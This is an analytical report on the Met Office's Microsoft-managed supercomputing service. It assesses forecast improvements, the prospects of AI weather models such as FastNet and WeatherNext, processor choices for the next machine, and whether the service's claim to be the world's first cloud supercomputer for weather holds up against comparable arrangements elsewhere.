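Most of the measured improvement came from better science and new observations. The forecasts the upgrade replaced were already running on Microsoft's machines, so the change of computer can't explain the improvement.

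The new computer may still have helped by speeding up research. Before scientists can adopt a change to the model, they have to test it on months of past weather, then test it again in combination with all the other changes. With more capacity they can try more ideas and reject the bad ones sooner. But moving to a new machine takes up the time of people who would otherwise be improving the model, which may be one reason customers waited more than three years for an upgrade. It would be easier to judge how much the computer helped if the Met Office published the number of trials it ran before and after the move.

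### The 14-day forecast

When the service began, Ewen, speaking for the Met Office, told Welsch that "in the near future" the computer would allow 14-day forecasts about as accurate as seven- to nine-day forecasts were then. He did not say how he was measuring accuracy.

If Ewen meant the ordinary sense of getting each day's weather right, his prediction is very unlikely to come true soon. Met Office forecasts gained three days of range over the past 30 years. His prediction requires another five to seven days, which would take 50 to 70 years at that rate. The January upgrade made little difference. If forecast errors grow by about a quarter with each extra day, a 1% reduction in error extends the useful forecast by about an hour, and a 2% reduction by about two hours.

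Chaos may also prevent it altogether. Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting individual weather systems at around two weeks, however good the model.

But the prediction is roughly true by one measure. Ken Mylne says in the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* that studies over many years show ensembles predict better than single runs. At long range, part of the reason is mathematical.

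Each day's weather departs from the average for the time of year, and *s* is the typical size of those departures. A forecaster who predicts the average every day has a mean squared error of *s*². A single model run with departures of realistic size has a mean squared error of 2*s*²(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the predicted and actual departures, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a useless one. The two errors are equal when *r* is 0.5, and below that a single run does worse than predicting the average. For large-scale pressure patterns, good models fall to an *r* of 0.5 after roughly nine or ten days.

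The average of a large, well-tuned ensemble has a mean squared error of about *s*²(1 − *r*²), which is never more than *s*². When the members disagree, their departures from normal cancel out and the average moves towards the normal weather for the season. If *r* has fallen to 0.3 by day 14, the error is 0.91*s*², the same as that of a single run with a correlation of about 0.55, which a good model might manage at eight or nine days.

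By that measure, a 14-day ensemble forecast is about as accurate as a nine-day single forecast, as it already was on the old computer. This is mostly because the 14-day forecast makes no firm predictions of unusual weather.

Another possible measure is reliability. A forecast is reliable if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days when it gives a 30% chance of rain. A 14-day forecast can be as reliable as an eight-day one, but so can a forecast that gives the average November chance of rain for every day of the month, which doesn't help anyone choose between dates. A useful forecast also has to differ from the seasonal average when the weather is going to be unusual, and forecasts get worse at this in the second week.

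Eighteen months after Ewen's prediction, the Met Office has published no accuracy scores for day 14 that would support it. Its own global ensemble stops at day ten. The Met Office says in *Ensemble forecasting* that it uses the ensemble from ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, for the medium to long range. The last four days of a 14-day forecast therefore depend mainly on ECMWF's computer, not the one Microsoft supplies.

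The Met Office is also cautious about the second week of its forecasts. Its new daily summaries for days 8 to 14 give a range of values instead of a single one, and it described their sunshine figures as suitable only for technical prototyping. Its public app gives hourly forecasts for up to ten days and only a general outlook after that. The BBC's new weather service, which uses Met Office data, also stops its hourly forecast at ten days, according to *BBC and Met Office launch new weather partnership* (Linden, 2026).

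The prediction could still prove more accurate. Generation 2 should have enough computing power to run a larger and longer ensemble, and AI weather models may extend the range of useful forecasts faster than more computing power alone would. Neither was part of the service in its first year.

### What have climate researchers gained?

Climate researchers have reported faster simulations, but without figures. In May 2025, Ségolène Berthou, who studies how the ocean and atmosphere affect each other, told Welsch that the model her team was preparing ran "faster and more smoothly" on the new machine, and that she expected to simulate longer periods as a result. Staff were still adapting the main climate model to run there at the time. The Met Office has not said how many years a model can simulate in a day of computing, the usual measure of speed, on either machine.

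Longer simulations help researchers study rare events. A storm that happens once a century on average should appear about once in a 100-year simulation, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. With six times the computing power, researchers could simulate 600 years and expect six such storms. The statistical uncertainty in their estimate of the storm's frequency would fall from about 100% to about 40%. That assumes they use all the extra capacity to simulate more years. Simon Vosper, the Met Office's science director, also wants finer grids and more complex models, which would increase the computing needed for each simulated year.

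Downtime matters much less to these researchers than to forecasters. At 99.77% availability, a simulation that runs for three months loses about five hours, plus any work done since it last saved its state. Their share of the machine has a far bigger effect on how much they can do.

Changing machines is more disruptive. Ewen told ITPro that many research projects last "ten or more years" and need conditions to stay constant. Before researchers continue a long experiment on a new machine, they have to check that its simulated climate has the same averages and extremes as before. With Generation 2 still to come, a ten-year project started in 2025 will probably have to move at least once.

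Slightly more has been published on seasonal forecasting, which falls between weather and climate. The January upgrade gave the Met Office's seasonal system the same new physics as the global weather model. Scientists also reran forecasts for past years to find and correct the model's recurring errors. Forecasts for northern winters improved, though the Met Office mentions "some statistical uncertainty". Each year provides only one winter to test against, so even several decades of past forecasts are a small sample.

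## Will AI forecasting models reduce the need for it?

AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models on many of the usual scores for global forecasts, and they can produce a forecast in minutes on one chip. But global forecasts take up only about 3% of the Met Office's 1.8-million-core system, and AI models still get most of their training data and starting conditions from physics-based models.

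### How an AI weather model works

An AI weather model learns from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather. The most widely used is ERA5, from ECMWF, the European forecasting centre. ECMWF used data assimilation to combine decades of observations with a single physics-based model, which filled the gaps and gave a complete picture of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940.

FastNet, which the Met Office is developing with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, is a fairly simple example. The first public version has grid points about 104 km apart, according to their *Model Card for FastNet-global* (2025). At each point it takes in the temperature, humidity, wind and pressure pattern at 13 levels, plus a few surface values. A neural network predicts how much each value will change over the next six hours. The computer adds those changes to the current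 values and feeds the result back in to predict the following six hours, reaching a ten-day forecast after 40 steps.

During training, the computer starts from a past state in ERA5, predicts the state six hours later and compares the prediction with ERA5's state for that time. It slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A model that predicts one step accurately can still go wrong over forty, because each step after the first starts from the model's own imperfect output. Researchers therefore finish the training on sequences of up to twelve steps.

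FastNet has no equations of motion programmed into it, and it covers six hours in one step. The Met Office's physics-based model has to advance four minutes at a time, so it takes 90 steps to cover the same period.

### How much computing it needs

Training takes far more computing than a single forecast, but researchers do it only once for each version of a model. Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, describe an experimental FastNet that makes 1.5 km forecasts for the UK alongside coarser global ones. They trained it on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol built from graphics processors (GPUs). The four training stages took 540, 720, 800 and 400 GPU-hours, or 2,460 in total.

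Running a trained AI model takes very little computing power. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that a 15-day global forecast takes under a minute on one TPU, Google's AI chip. The physics-based forecast in the table is the Met Office's main global run.

| Job | Processors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 1.5 km FastNet | 16 to 64 GPUs | About 75 hours, once |
| 15-day global forecast, Google DeepMind | 1 TPU | Under a minute |
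| Seven-day global forecast, Met Office physics model | 414 nodes | 58 minutes |

ECMWF's figures are similar. Its technical paper *AIFS* (2024) compares an AI forecast that takes minutes on one GPU with a physics-based forecast that runs on about 1,000 ordinary processors. When its AI model entered daily use, ECMWF (2025) said the model used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

That figure leaves out training, but including it makes little difference. Isambard-AI's processors draw up to about a kilowatt each, so training FastNet used at most about 2,500 kilowatt-hours. If the processors in a Met Office node draw half a kilowatt, a seven-day physics forecast uses about 200 kilowatt-hours, and the day's four main global runs use about 560. Training took roughly as much electricity as four or five days of those runs.

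Researchers also train many versions that nobody ends up using. Chappell and colleagues trained three variants, which together needed about two and a half times as much computing as one. At a London event described in the Met Office's *From data to decisions*, Niall Robinson of NVIDIA, which makes GPUs, considered AI "nothing but positive" for the energy needed to make a forecast. Michèle Weiland of EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, objected that the work before the first forecast is very energy intensive, though she thought it could be a worthwhile use of energy.

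### Why it runs on graphics processors

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. The multiplications are largely independent of one another and don't need many decimal places, so they suit a GPU, which has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction together.

The Met Office's machine is built from general-purpose processors (CPUs). Charles Ewen of the Met Office told Computer Weekly that it is among the five largest groups of CPUs in the world. A CPU has fewer cores than a graphics processor (GPU), but each core can follow its own instructions. This helps in a physics-based model, where one column of air may contain a thunderstorm and the next may be clear. Physics code also does relatively little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so much of a GPU's speed can be wasted unless programmers reorganise the code.

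CPUs can also run AI models, but more slowly than GPUs. FastNet's published version runs on either, so the Met Office could use AI forecasts without replacing its supercomputer.

### The models now in use

ECMWF was the first major centre to rely on its own AI model every day. It began running the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) beside its physics-based model in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. It added a 51-member ensemble that July, and later reported scores up to 25% better than those of its physics-based ensemble, although temperature forecasts about 16 km up were worse. In May 2026 it upgraded its AI and physics-based systems together. ECMWF (2026) says the new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, with substantially better results than the physics-based model at medium range.

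Hurricanes provide a more independent test, because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks every forecast against the storm's actual path after the season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that in 2025 the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble was slightly more accurate than NHC's official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate from 48 to 120 hours ahead. Its forecasts of wind strength in the Atlantic were about as good as NHC's at most ranges.

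The Met Office's own global model did much worse in the same report. From 2023 to 2025, it ranked in the middle of the models for Atlantic tracks and was one of the two worst for eastern Pacific tracks.

DeepMind's lead has since grown. By 6 September 2026, its track forecasts were up to 30% better than NHC's at five days, according to figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were level on wind strength. The AI forecasts also changed more from one run to the next, which matters to officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

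Google's latest model, WeatherNext 3, produces a new 64-member ensemble every hour. Its surface forecasts have a grid spacing of about 11 km, close to the Met Office's 10 km. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared the model's live forecasts with those of ECMWF's upgraded AI ensemble over six weeks of summer 2026. The Google model's errors higher in the atmosphere were about 10% smaller than the ECMWF ensemble's in the first week of the forecast.

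They also tested a year of forecasts at weather stations they had kept out of the training data. Temperature errors in the first few days were up to 40% smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Part of that advantage comes from training the model on other stations, which corrects for local differences. Weather services already make similar corrections before publishing a forecast, so the public would see a smaller improvement.

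### Blurring, and FastNet's answer to it

Early AI models produced smooth maps with weak storms because researchers scored them on squared error in training. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall on just one of two towns, with an equal chance of each. A forecast of 10 mm for one town and none for the other has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, which averages 100. A forecast of 5 mm for both always has an error of 50, half that average, even though it can't come true.

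A model that aims for the smallest average error will therefore blur anything it can't place exactly. To avoid this, ECMWF and Google train their ensembles on a probability score that rewards a realistic range of outcomes, while FastNet's designers penalise each forecast for having too little variation at any particular scale. According to the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, the penalty gave stronger and more realistic winds, though the tests covered only two storms, Hurricane Ian in 2022 and Storm Ciarán in 2023.

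The Met Office says FastNet is about as accurate as its physics-based global model, and more accurate on some measures. In the published tests for 2022, researchers converted the forecasts to a grid with points as far apart as London and Birmingham before scoring them. The tests also used ERA5 as the truth, which favours FastNet because it was trained on ERA5. If the comparison with the global model used the same grid, it shows that FastNet predicts large weather systems well, but gives little evidence about local detail.

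The Met Office runs FastNet in near real time as a trial, starting from Unified Model data, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* page. FastNet is not operational, and a second version is in development using a shared software framework called Anemoi.

The experimental 1.5 km version matters most for UK forecasts. Chappell and colleagues ran it every six hours through 2023 and checked it against 114 UK stations. Of the three training methods they compared, the best breaks each map into features of different sizes, then penalises the forecast if features of any size are too weak or in the wrong place. It produced much sharper rain forecasts with hardly any loss of accuracy at individual stations.

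All three variants still underestimated the heaviest rain. They also give results only every six hours, and a summer thunderstorm can start and end within two hours. The scores compare the variants with one another, not with the Met Office's physics-based UK forecast, so they don't show how close the model is to replacing that forecast.

### Which weaknesses remain?

AI models underestimate winds in tropical cyclones partly because of their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examines two Google models' forecasts of 53 tropical cyclones from 2025. Both models predicted the storms' paths better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble but underestimated the winds. The ERA5 dataset underestimates these winds even more, so a model trained on it learns from storms that are weaker than the real ones.

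DeepMind largely solved the problem of forecasting hurricanes as too weak by also training its hurricane model on expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms. ECMWF took longer. Its AI model showed no skill at predicting hurricane strength in 2025, and in August 2026 it introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the previous season. The correction applies only to the single forecast and not yet to the ensemble. ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill at predicting hurricane strength in 2025, so the problem is not unique to AI.

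Heavy rain may still be a weakness. Rasp and colleagues found large improvements in WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts, but tested only amounts up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain is too rare to score reliably. A flood forecaster may be worried about ten times that amount. Individual forecasts also contain faint hexagonal patterns from the model's internal grid, and temperatures can jump between six-hour steps. The patterns are weaker in the ensemble median, which is what many users need.

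Forecasts of unprecedented weather are hard to test because the record contains few comparable events. The Met Office warns that AI models may struggle with rare or extreme events because they don't fully capture the physics. ECMWF first trains its model on data from 1979 to 2022, and those 44 years have only a 36% chance of including a once-in-a-century event at any given place. However, weather that would break a record in Britain may be ordinary elsewhere, and a global model learns from both places. AI can also help predict some rare events. DeepMind's model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica in 2025.

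Climate simulation is the work that AI is least likely to take over soon. The climate of 2080 will include combinations of temperature, moisture and sea ice that no reanalysis contains, and nobody can check a forecast of it for decades. The equations of motion in physics-based models will still hold, although these models also contain estimates, such as those for clouds, that scientists have tuned to today's climate.

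### What AI still takes from physics

Nearly all the leading models depend on a physics-based system for both their training data and the starting state of each forecast, called the analysis. WeatherNext 3 still needs the analysis, but it depends on a physics-based system less than most because it also takes in satellite images directly. At 14:00, for example, it can use images from 13:00, while the latest full analysis from ECMWF dates from 06:00. The images make its rain forecasts two to three hours more up to date than if it ran only every six hours.

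This dependence causes problems when the physics-based system changes. After ECMWF upgraded its system in May 2026, the starting states differed slightly from those the AI model had learned from. ECMWF had trained the new AIFS on test data from the upgrade to prepare for this, but the model's scores still fell in places, most of all in the Arctic, according to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*.

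Several groups are trying to forecast from observations alone. Rasp and colleagues call the results promising, but say that most of the global models are either not operational or coarser than physics-based ones. One difficulty, which they met in their own work, is that some places have few weather stations. WeatherNext 3's temperature forecasts had large errors in such places, including the Andes and the Himalayas. To reduce these errors, the researchers added 2,000 artificial stations for each hour, with values taken from ERA5 or from ECMWF's recent analyses and short forecasts.

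If such models succeed, weather services will no longer need a physics-based model to prepare each forecast. Until then, AI can replace the forecast but not the data assimilation before it. In the Met Office's main global run, processing the observations and estimating the starting state take about 12% of the computing, and the forecast takes 88%. Replacing the forecast would save less than 88%, because the assimilation needs short physics-based forecasts.

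### How much of the machine could AI replace?

The Met Office expects to use both methods. Ewen described AI to Computer Weekly as one tool among many and wants the "best blend" of the two. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, also expects a blend and says the organisation will change its operations only "when the weight of scientific evidence is clear". The Met Office argues that supercomputers will remain essential, partly to produce the data that AI models learn from.

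Evidence supports the view that AI already makes much of the computing for global forecasts unnecessary, but these forecasts are a small part of the system's work. The Met Office's daily global runs, including the ensembles, need about as much computing as 23 seven-day forecasts. If each of those used 3% of the system for an hour, together they would need the equivalent of the whole system for about 40 minutes a day, or 3% of its time. The UK forecasts need about the same amount, by a rougher estimate.

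Most of the capacity is therefore for research, climate simulations and cover for breakdowns. A serious argument for a smaller machine has to cover research as well as forecasts. If AI took over the forecasts, there would be much less reason to test changes to the physics-based model. AI models would still need training data and starting states, but not every country would have to produce them. The UK already helps to fund ECMWF, which produces both, and Google has publicly released the code of its 2025 hurricane model.

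This argument is weaker for the UK's own weather. ERA5's grid spacing is about 30 km, too coarse to show individual thunderstorms. The experimental FastNet model learned local detail from the Met Office's 1.5 km analyses, which come from its physics-based UK model. If the Met Office stopped running that model, it would lose the starting states for such forecasts and its source of new training data.

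The Met Office, which has a supercomputing contract until 2032, and Google and NVIDIA, which sell AI computing, all have a stake in this question. The published results give the Met Office good reason to move its global forecasts to AI within the next few years, but much less reason so far to use it for forecasting heavy rain over the UK. Moving the global forecasts would free so little of the supercomputer's capacity that it hardly affects how big Generation 2 should be, which depends far more on the climate and research programmes.

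### Which processors should Generation 2 have?

For decades the Met Office could count on each new computer being much faster than the last for about the same money. At the London event, Richard Lawrence of the Met Office said this had "changed dramatically" over the previous two years. On a slide about the future, Selwood and Catlow say this is because chips are improving more slowly and demand is raising the price of silicon and electricity. They end the slide by asking whether AI is "a potential saviour".

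AI could help most with work that would take physics-based models too much computing time. In 2026 DeepMind began producing 1,000 possible futures for each tropical cyclone. Each run of a physics-based ensemble of that size, on the Met Office's 20 km grid, would occupy the Met Office's whole system for more than eight hours. If an AI chip takes a minute per forecast, 60 chips could produce all 1,000 in about 17 minutes.

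The Met Office would therefore need only a modest number of GPUs to run AI forecasts. Training needs more GPUs, but only from time to time, and the Met Office can rent them from Azure or use a national machine such as Isambard-AI. Its AI plans alone do not justify building Generation 2 mainly from GPUs.

The harder decision is whether to run the physics on GPUs as well. GPUs do more arithmetic per unit of electricity than CPUs, and most of the world's leading supercomputers now rely on them. But Weiland warned that scientific code "hasn't fully caught up", and that AI now drives hardware development. Chip makers have mostly been adding capacity for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, while parts of a weather model need higher precision. Lange, Reuter and colleagues report in *ECMWF Newsletter #186* that ECMWF has spent several years adapting core parts of its physics-based model to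 GPUs, with help from other weather services.

The Met Office designed its LFRic software to make this easier, but the first operational LFRic forecasts are due at about the same time as Generation 2. Microsoft will have to order the chips well before then, without anyone having run the complete forecasting system on GPUs to a daily deadline.

The contract may also favour CPUs, because its capacity target for Generation 2 is based on how much forecasting work the system can do, not on petaflops. If that work still consists of physics-based models, GPUs that run only AI would not count towards the target.

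The lower-risk choice is to use CPUs for most of the dedicated machine and rent GPUs as the AI models improve. If LFRic later runs well on GPUs, the Met Office can rent more of them, since they are an ordinary Azure product. If it bought mainly GPUs and LFRic was not ready for them, it would have much more trouble finding a spare CPU supercomputer big enough for the national forecast.

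## Is it the first of its kind?

The Met Office may well be the first to both compute national forecasts in a cloud and hand its weather supercomputer over to a supplier, but that depends on whether its machines count as cloud computing. Other weather services had already done one or the other. By 2019 New Zealand's national weather service was running all its forecasting models on Amazon's cloud, and since 2022 a contractor has run the supercomputers behind US forecasts as a fully managed service.

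### What counts as a cloud?

The usual definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, list five characteristics that a cloud service must have:

- On-demand self-service: customers can obtain computing time or storage without anyone at the supplier having to act.
- Broad network access: customers can use the service over a network from ordinary devices.
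- Resource pooling: the supplier shares its equipment among several customers and reassigns it as their needs change.
- Rapid elasticity: customers can quickly take on more capacity and give it back.
- Measured service: the supplier meters what each customer uses, usually to charge for it.

Nothing obliges the Met Office to follow an American definition, but the claim is hard to test without one.

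NIST later published a guide to applying the definition, *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018). Under the guide, the supplier must be able to offer all five characteristics, but the customer need not use them. For self-service, network access and elasticity, the guide gives a strict test and a looser one. The strict test for elasticity requires capacity to change automatically and almost immediately. The looser test requires only that it change fast enough for the particular customer.

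The Met Office's service has three main parts, which give different results.

| | Cray quadrants | Azure HB clusters | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | For running jobs, not for adding capacity | Yes | Yes |
| Network access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pooling | Only among Met Office teams | Yes | Unclear |
| Elasticity | No | Yes | Probably |
| Metering | Probably | Yes | Probably |

The HB clusters pass easily because they are an ordinary Azure product. The archive probably passes on most points, since scientists can store and retrieve data themselves and it has room to grow. Whether it counts as pooled depends on how much of its equipment other Azure customers share, which is unclear.

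The quadrants, which compute the forecasts, are the difficult case. Met Office staff start more than 200,000 jobs a day without asking Microsoft, but those jobs share equipment that the Met Office is already paying for. Adding a fifth quadrant would take a new agreement and months of building work. Charles Ewen, the Met Office's chief information officer, described to Welsch a case in which it wants more capacity for a research project. The rented clusters would be the obvious place to get it.

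The quadrants also serve a single customer. In the Met Office's account of the system's first year, Erin Chapple of Microsoft described it as "dedicated specifically to weather forecasting". Under Simmon's test, a service can count as pooled if several customers could share it, even if only one does. The hardware probably allows sharing, because a Swiss computing centre shares a machine from the same HPE Cray EX line among many users. It is not clear whether Microsoft has set up the quadrants to allow it.

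### Could it be a private cloud?

Microsoft could reply that the quadrants are a private cloud, which Mell and Grance define as a cloud that serves one organisation, even if another company owns and runs it. The forecasting and climate teams would then be the customers who share the equipment.

But a private cloud needs all five characteristics, including elasticity. The quadrants could qualify only on the loosest reading of elasticity, in which a team has elastic capacity if it can use more processors on days when other teams need fewer. By that standard the Met Office's old Cray in Exeter was also a cloud, because several teams shared it over a network and started their own jobs, and NIST allows a private cloud to be on the customer's premises. Meeting that standard therefore doesn't show that the Met Office has moved to the cloud.

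Simmon warned that some suppliers reportedly call their products cloud services when they lack the essential characteristics, and that the many names ending in "as a service" make it harder to tell which ones qualify. Microsoft calls the Met Office's arrangement "supercomputing-as-a-service", though Sheppard accurately described it in 2021 as a blend of "dedicated and public cloud services". The Met Office's later phrase, "entirely in the cloud", is not accurate by NIST's definition.

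Dedicated machines make economic sense if they are kept busy. Suppose a processor rented by the hour costs three times as much per hour as one on a long contract. Renting is then cheaper for anyone who needs the processor for less than eight hours a day. The Met Office's main global forecast takes about an hour, four times a day, so for that job alone renting would halve the cost. But if research keeps the same processors busy for the other 20 hours, renting would triple it.

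### Forecasts that were in the cloud earlier

New Zealand's MetService had much more to gain from renting by the hour. Its data centre was full, and was in a basement on a hill, under an aircraft landing route and on three earthquake faults. After the Christchurch earthquake of 2011, MetService decided to run its forecasts somewhere safer. According to *A journey into the long white Cloud* (Ziegler, 2019), it began moving them to Amazon's cloud in 2012, although Amazon then had no data centre in New Zealand.

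The number of servers MetService rented rose and fell in a 12-hour cycle as its models ran. MetService saved about 60% by buying capacity at "spot" prices, which are low because Amazon is selling what other customers don't need and can take it back at short notice. Forecasts have deadlines, so MetService wrote software that automatically replaced lost servers and could move the work between Amazon's regions. Ziegler put the total cost at 75% less than owning the equipment. Some data stayed in New Zealand, partly because of privacy law and partly because aviation needed a more dependable connection than the undersea cable.

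The Amazon service that MetService used met all of NIST's tests for a cloud service, and a country's forecasts depended on it more than five years before the Met Office's switch. It was not fully managed, because Amazon looked after the hardware while MetService's own staff designed and ran the system on top of it. The job was also much smaller than the Met Office's, because MetService runs regional models and takes its global forecasts from other centres.

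Private companies have also shown that a public cloud can handle global forecasts. Maxar, an American satellite and data company, has run the US government's global model, including the ensemble, on Amazon's cloud since June 2019. Cecelski, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) report in *An Elastic Multiarchitecture Cloud-based High Performance Computing Environment* that Maxar uses more than 40,000 processor cores and rents most of them only while a forecast is running. The Met Office's main global forecast uses roughly 53,000, so Maxar's work is on a similar scale. Since 2019, Maxar has more than tripled the cores for its single forecast, which helped to halve the running time.

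DTN, another private forecaster, began testing Amazon's cloud in autumn 2020 because it wanted to run its models more often, according to DTN's *High Performance Weather Computing in the Cloud*.

These companies' forecasts are operational in the sense that paying customers use them every day. But no national warning service depends on them, and if Maxar's run fails, the government's own run of the same model is still available.

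### America's managed supercomputers

The closest precedent for the Met Office's contract is in the United States. In February 2020, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the National Weather Service, awarded a contract to the American contractor General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT). It is worth up to $505 million over eight years, with an option for two more. In *NOAA awards General Dynamics high performance computing contract*, GDIT promised "supercomputing resources as-a-service", more than a year before Microsoft used a similar phrase for the Met Office's system.

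US forecasts moved to GDIT's two machines on 28 June 2022. Microsoft was due to start the Met Office's service that July, so NOAA would have been first by a few days even if Microsoft had been on time. The US machines, Dogwood in Virginia and Cactus in Arizona, are identical, so either can take over from the other. At a press briefing published by NOAA (2022), David Michaud of the Weather Service said the contract covered the buildings and technical support as well as the computers. Ken Graham, the Weather Service's director, called it a "total Managed Service Contract".

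The Met Office specified the amount of forecasting work it wanted and judged bids partly on cost. NOAA instead announced how much it would spend, and GDIT and IBM competed to offer the best system for that sum, according to Washington Technology's *Unique procurement approach triples weather forecasting power* (2022). Both contracts have a fixed price, so GDIT has to absorb any rise in wages or power costs, much as Microsoft does. NOAA already relied on a contractor before GDIT, as IBM held the previous contract.

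According to NOAA's *Increased computing power will enable a significant upgrade*, Dogwood and Cactus have a combined peak of 29 petaflops even after an upgrade. That is about half of the Met Office's 60. Apart from size, they are much like the quadrants: dedicated Cray machines, in buildings the supplier provides, at a fixed price. They would get about the same results on NIST's five points. If the quadrants are a cloud because of how they work, then so are Dogwood and Cactus, and NOAA was first.

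The real difference is that Microsoft has connected the quadrants to its public cloud.

### NOAA's move to Google Cloud

On 27 July 2026 NOAA announced that it would move its operational forecasting from these supercomputers to the commercial cloud, with Google as the main provider. Staff are first setting up the computing system on Google Cloud, and will then move the forecasting models across one by one. NOAA plans to transfer its operations, including its main global forecast and global ensemble, through early 2027, and to finish the whole move by December 2027. The eight-year main term of the GDIT contract would end in February 2028 if counted from the award, so NOAA may have planned to finish before then.

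Mitchell (2026) explains in *Modernizing the skies* that the forecasts will run on H4D, a type of virtual machine. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that software presents to the customer as a separate computer. H4D machines have AMD processors and a fast network that lets many of them work on one forecast. Google also rents them to other customers. NOAA expects to add computing power immediately when it needs more, for example during hurricane season.

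NOAA's plan is a much clearer case of cloud computing than the Met Office's quadrants, because NOAA's forecasts will run on shared, elastic equipment, whereas in Britain only the supporting work does. It is less clear whether NOAA's new service will be fully managed. NOAA named Google as the infrastructure provider but did not mention GDIT or anyone else as the operator.

NOAA called itself "one of the first" forecasting centres to make such a move, and Google (2026) used the same words, so neither claims an outright first. According to NOAA's timetable, its move was still under way when the Met Office made its announcement in November.

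### Two European alternatives

ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, has kept its supercomputers in its own data centre in Bologna and runs a cloud service alongside them. In *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services*, Michael Hawkins, who is in charge of both, says that for a weather forecast "computing cannot be treated as a best-effort resource". He means that a forecasting centre needs a guarantee that processors will be free when it needs them.

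This is a good argument for reserving machines, but not for owning them. The Met Office has reserved machines under its contract with Microsoft, so it has the guarantee too. The argument applies more to NOAA, which will need Google to guarantee capacity on equipment other customers also use. Hawkins also wants to keep the computers under European control, which does depend on who owns them.

ECMWF shares its supercomputers more widely than the Met Office does, giving a quarter of the capacity to its member and co-operating states for their own work. Its cloud service, the European Weather Cloud, is a joint project with EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite agency. People use it to analyse forecasts and satellite data without first downloading them. It is not open to everybody, and its users are mainly weather services, public institutions and approved research projects (Abellan, *The European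 Weather Cloud is now operational*).

MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, runs its forecasts on Alps, a supercomputer it shares with other organisations. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre owns and runs Alps, and also uses it for university research, a physics institute and AI training. Bianco, Kraushaar and colleagues explain how the sharing works in *Redefining Weather Forecasting Systems*. Engineers write configuration files that describe the processors and software each user needs. An automated system uses these files to set up a separate "vCluster" (versatile software-defined cluster) within Alps. Each vCluster behaves like a small supercomputer.

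MeteoSwiss has two of these clusters. Slides from a 2025 workshop (ECMWF, 2025) show that the one for daily forecasts has a fixed 44 nodes with graphics processors, so that no other work can delay a forecast. The other is for research and varies between 30 and 54 such nodes. If the forecasting cluster fails, engineers can quickly reconfigure the research cluster to produce the forecasts. The two sites, Lugano and Lausanne, alternate between these roles.

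The Swiss forecasts moved to Alps on 28 May 2024, a year before the British ones moved to Microsoft's system. Alps is closer to NIST's definition of cloud computing than the quadrants are, because it serves many customers and part of MeteoSwiss's share can grow and shrink. Yet Bianco and colleagues call it only "cloud-like". Russo (2026) reports that engineers also ran one of MeteoSwiss's models on Google Cloud, but this was a demonstration, not a daily service.

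| Forecaster | Who provides the machines? | Who runs the system? | Shared with other customers? | Can it grow on demand? | Do national forecasts depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetService | Amazon | MetService | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 2019 |
| Maxar | Amazon | Maxar | Yes | Yes | No |
| NOAA, current | GDIT | GDIT | No | No | Yes, since June 2022 |
| MeteoSwiss | Swiss computing centre | Mainly the centre | Yes | Research cluster only | Yes, since May 2024 |
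| Met Office | Microsoft | Microsoft | Not the quadrants | Not the quadrants | Yes, since May 2025 |
| NOAA, planned | Google | Not announced | Yes | Yes | From 2027 |
| ECMWF | ECMWF | ECMWF | With member states | No | Yes, in many countries |

### Which version of the claim is true?

The Met Office called its system the "world's first fully managed cloud supercomputing service for weather and climate science". The claim is defensible if it refers to the whole arrangement. The Met Office appears to be the first national weather service to run its global forecasts and climate research on supercomputers that a major cloud company owns, manages and has connected to its public cloud. None of the other forecasters in the table had done that by May 2025. A service not in the table might have, though a project of that size would be hard to keep secret.

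Shorter versions of the claim are wrong. MetService, another national service, was forecasting from the cloud years before the Met Office, and NOAA already had two fully managed weather supercomputers in 2022. If "cloud supercomputing" means running the forecasts themselves on shared, elastic equipment, the Met Office doesn't do it. The Science Museum shortens the claim to "cloud-based supercomputer", which leaves out "fully managed" and implies that the supercomputer itself is the cloud.

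Ewen used a more careful term when he told Computer Weekly that the system was, "in my assessment, at least, the only truly cloud-integrated scientific supercomputer". "Cloud-integrated" describes a dedicated machine with a cloud attached better than "cloud" does.

In other respects Ewen was claiming more than the Met Office did in November. "Only" is stronger than "first", and "scientific" covers every field that uses supercomputers, not just weather and climate. ECMWF has a supercomputer and a cloud in the same data centre, and the Swiss have built cloud methods into the supercomputer itself. Ewen can exclude both if "truly" means integrated with a large public cloud, where a customer can rent far more capacity than any weather service owns. On that reading he may have been right when he made the claim in spring 2026, but it is unlikely to stay true for long, because NOAA plans to have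 all its operational forecasting on Google's public cloud by the end of 2027.

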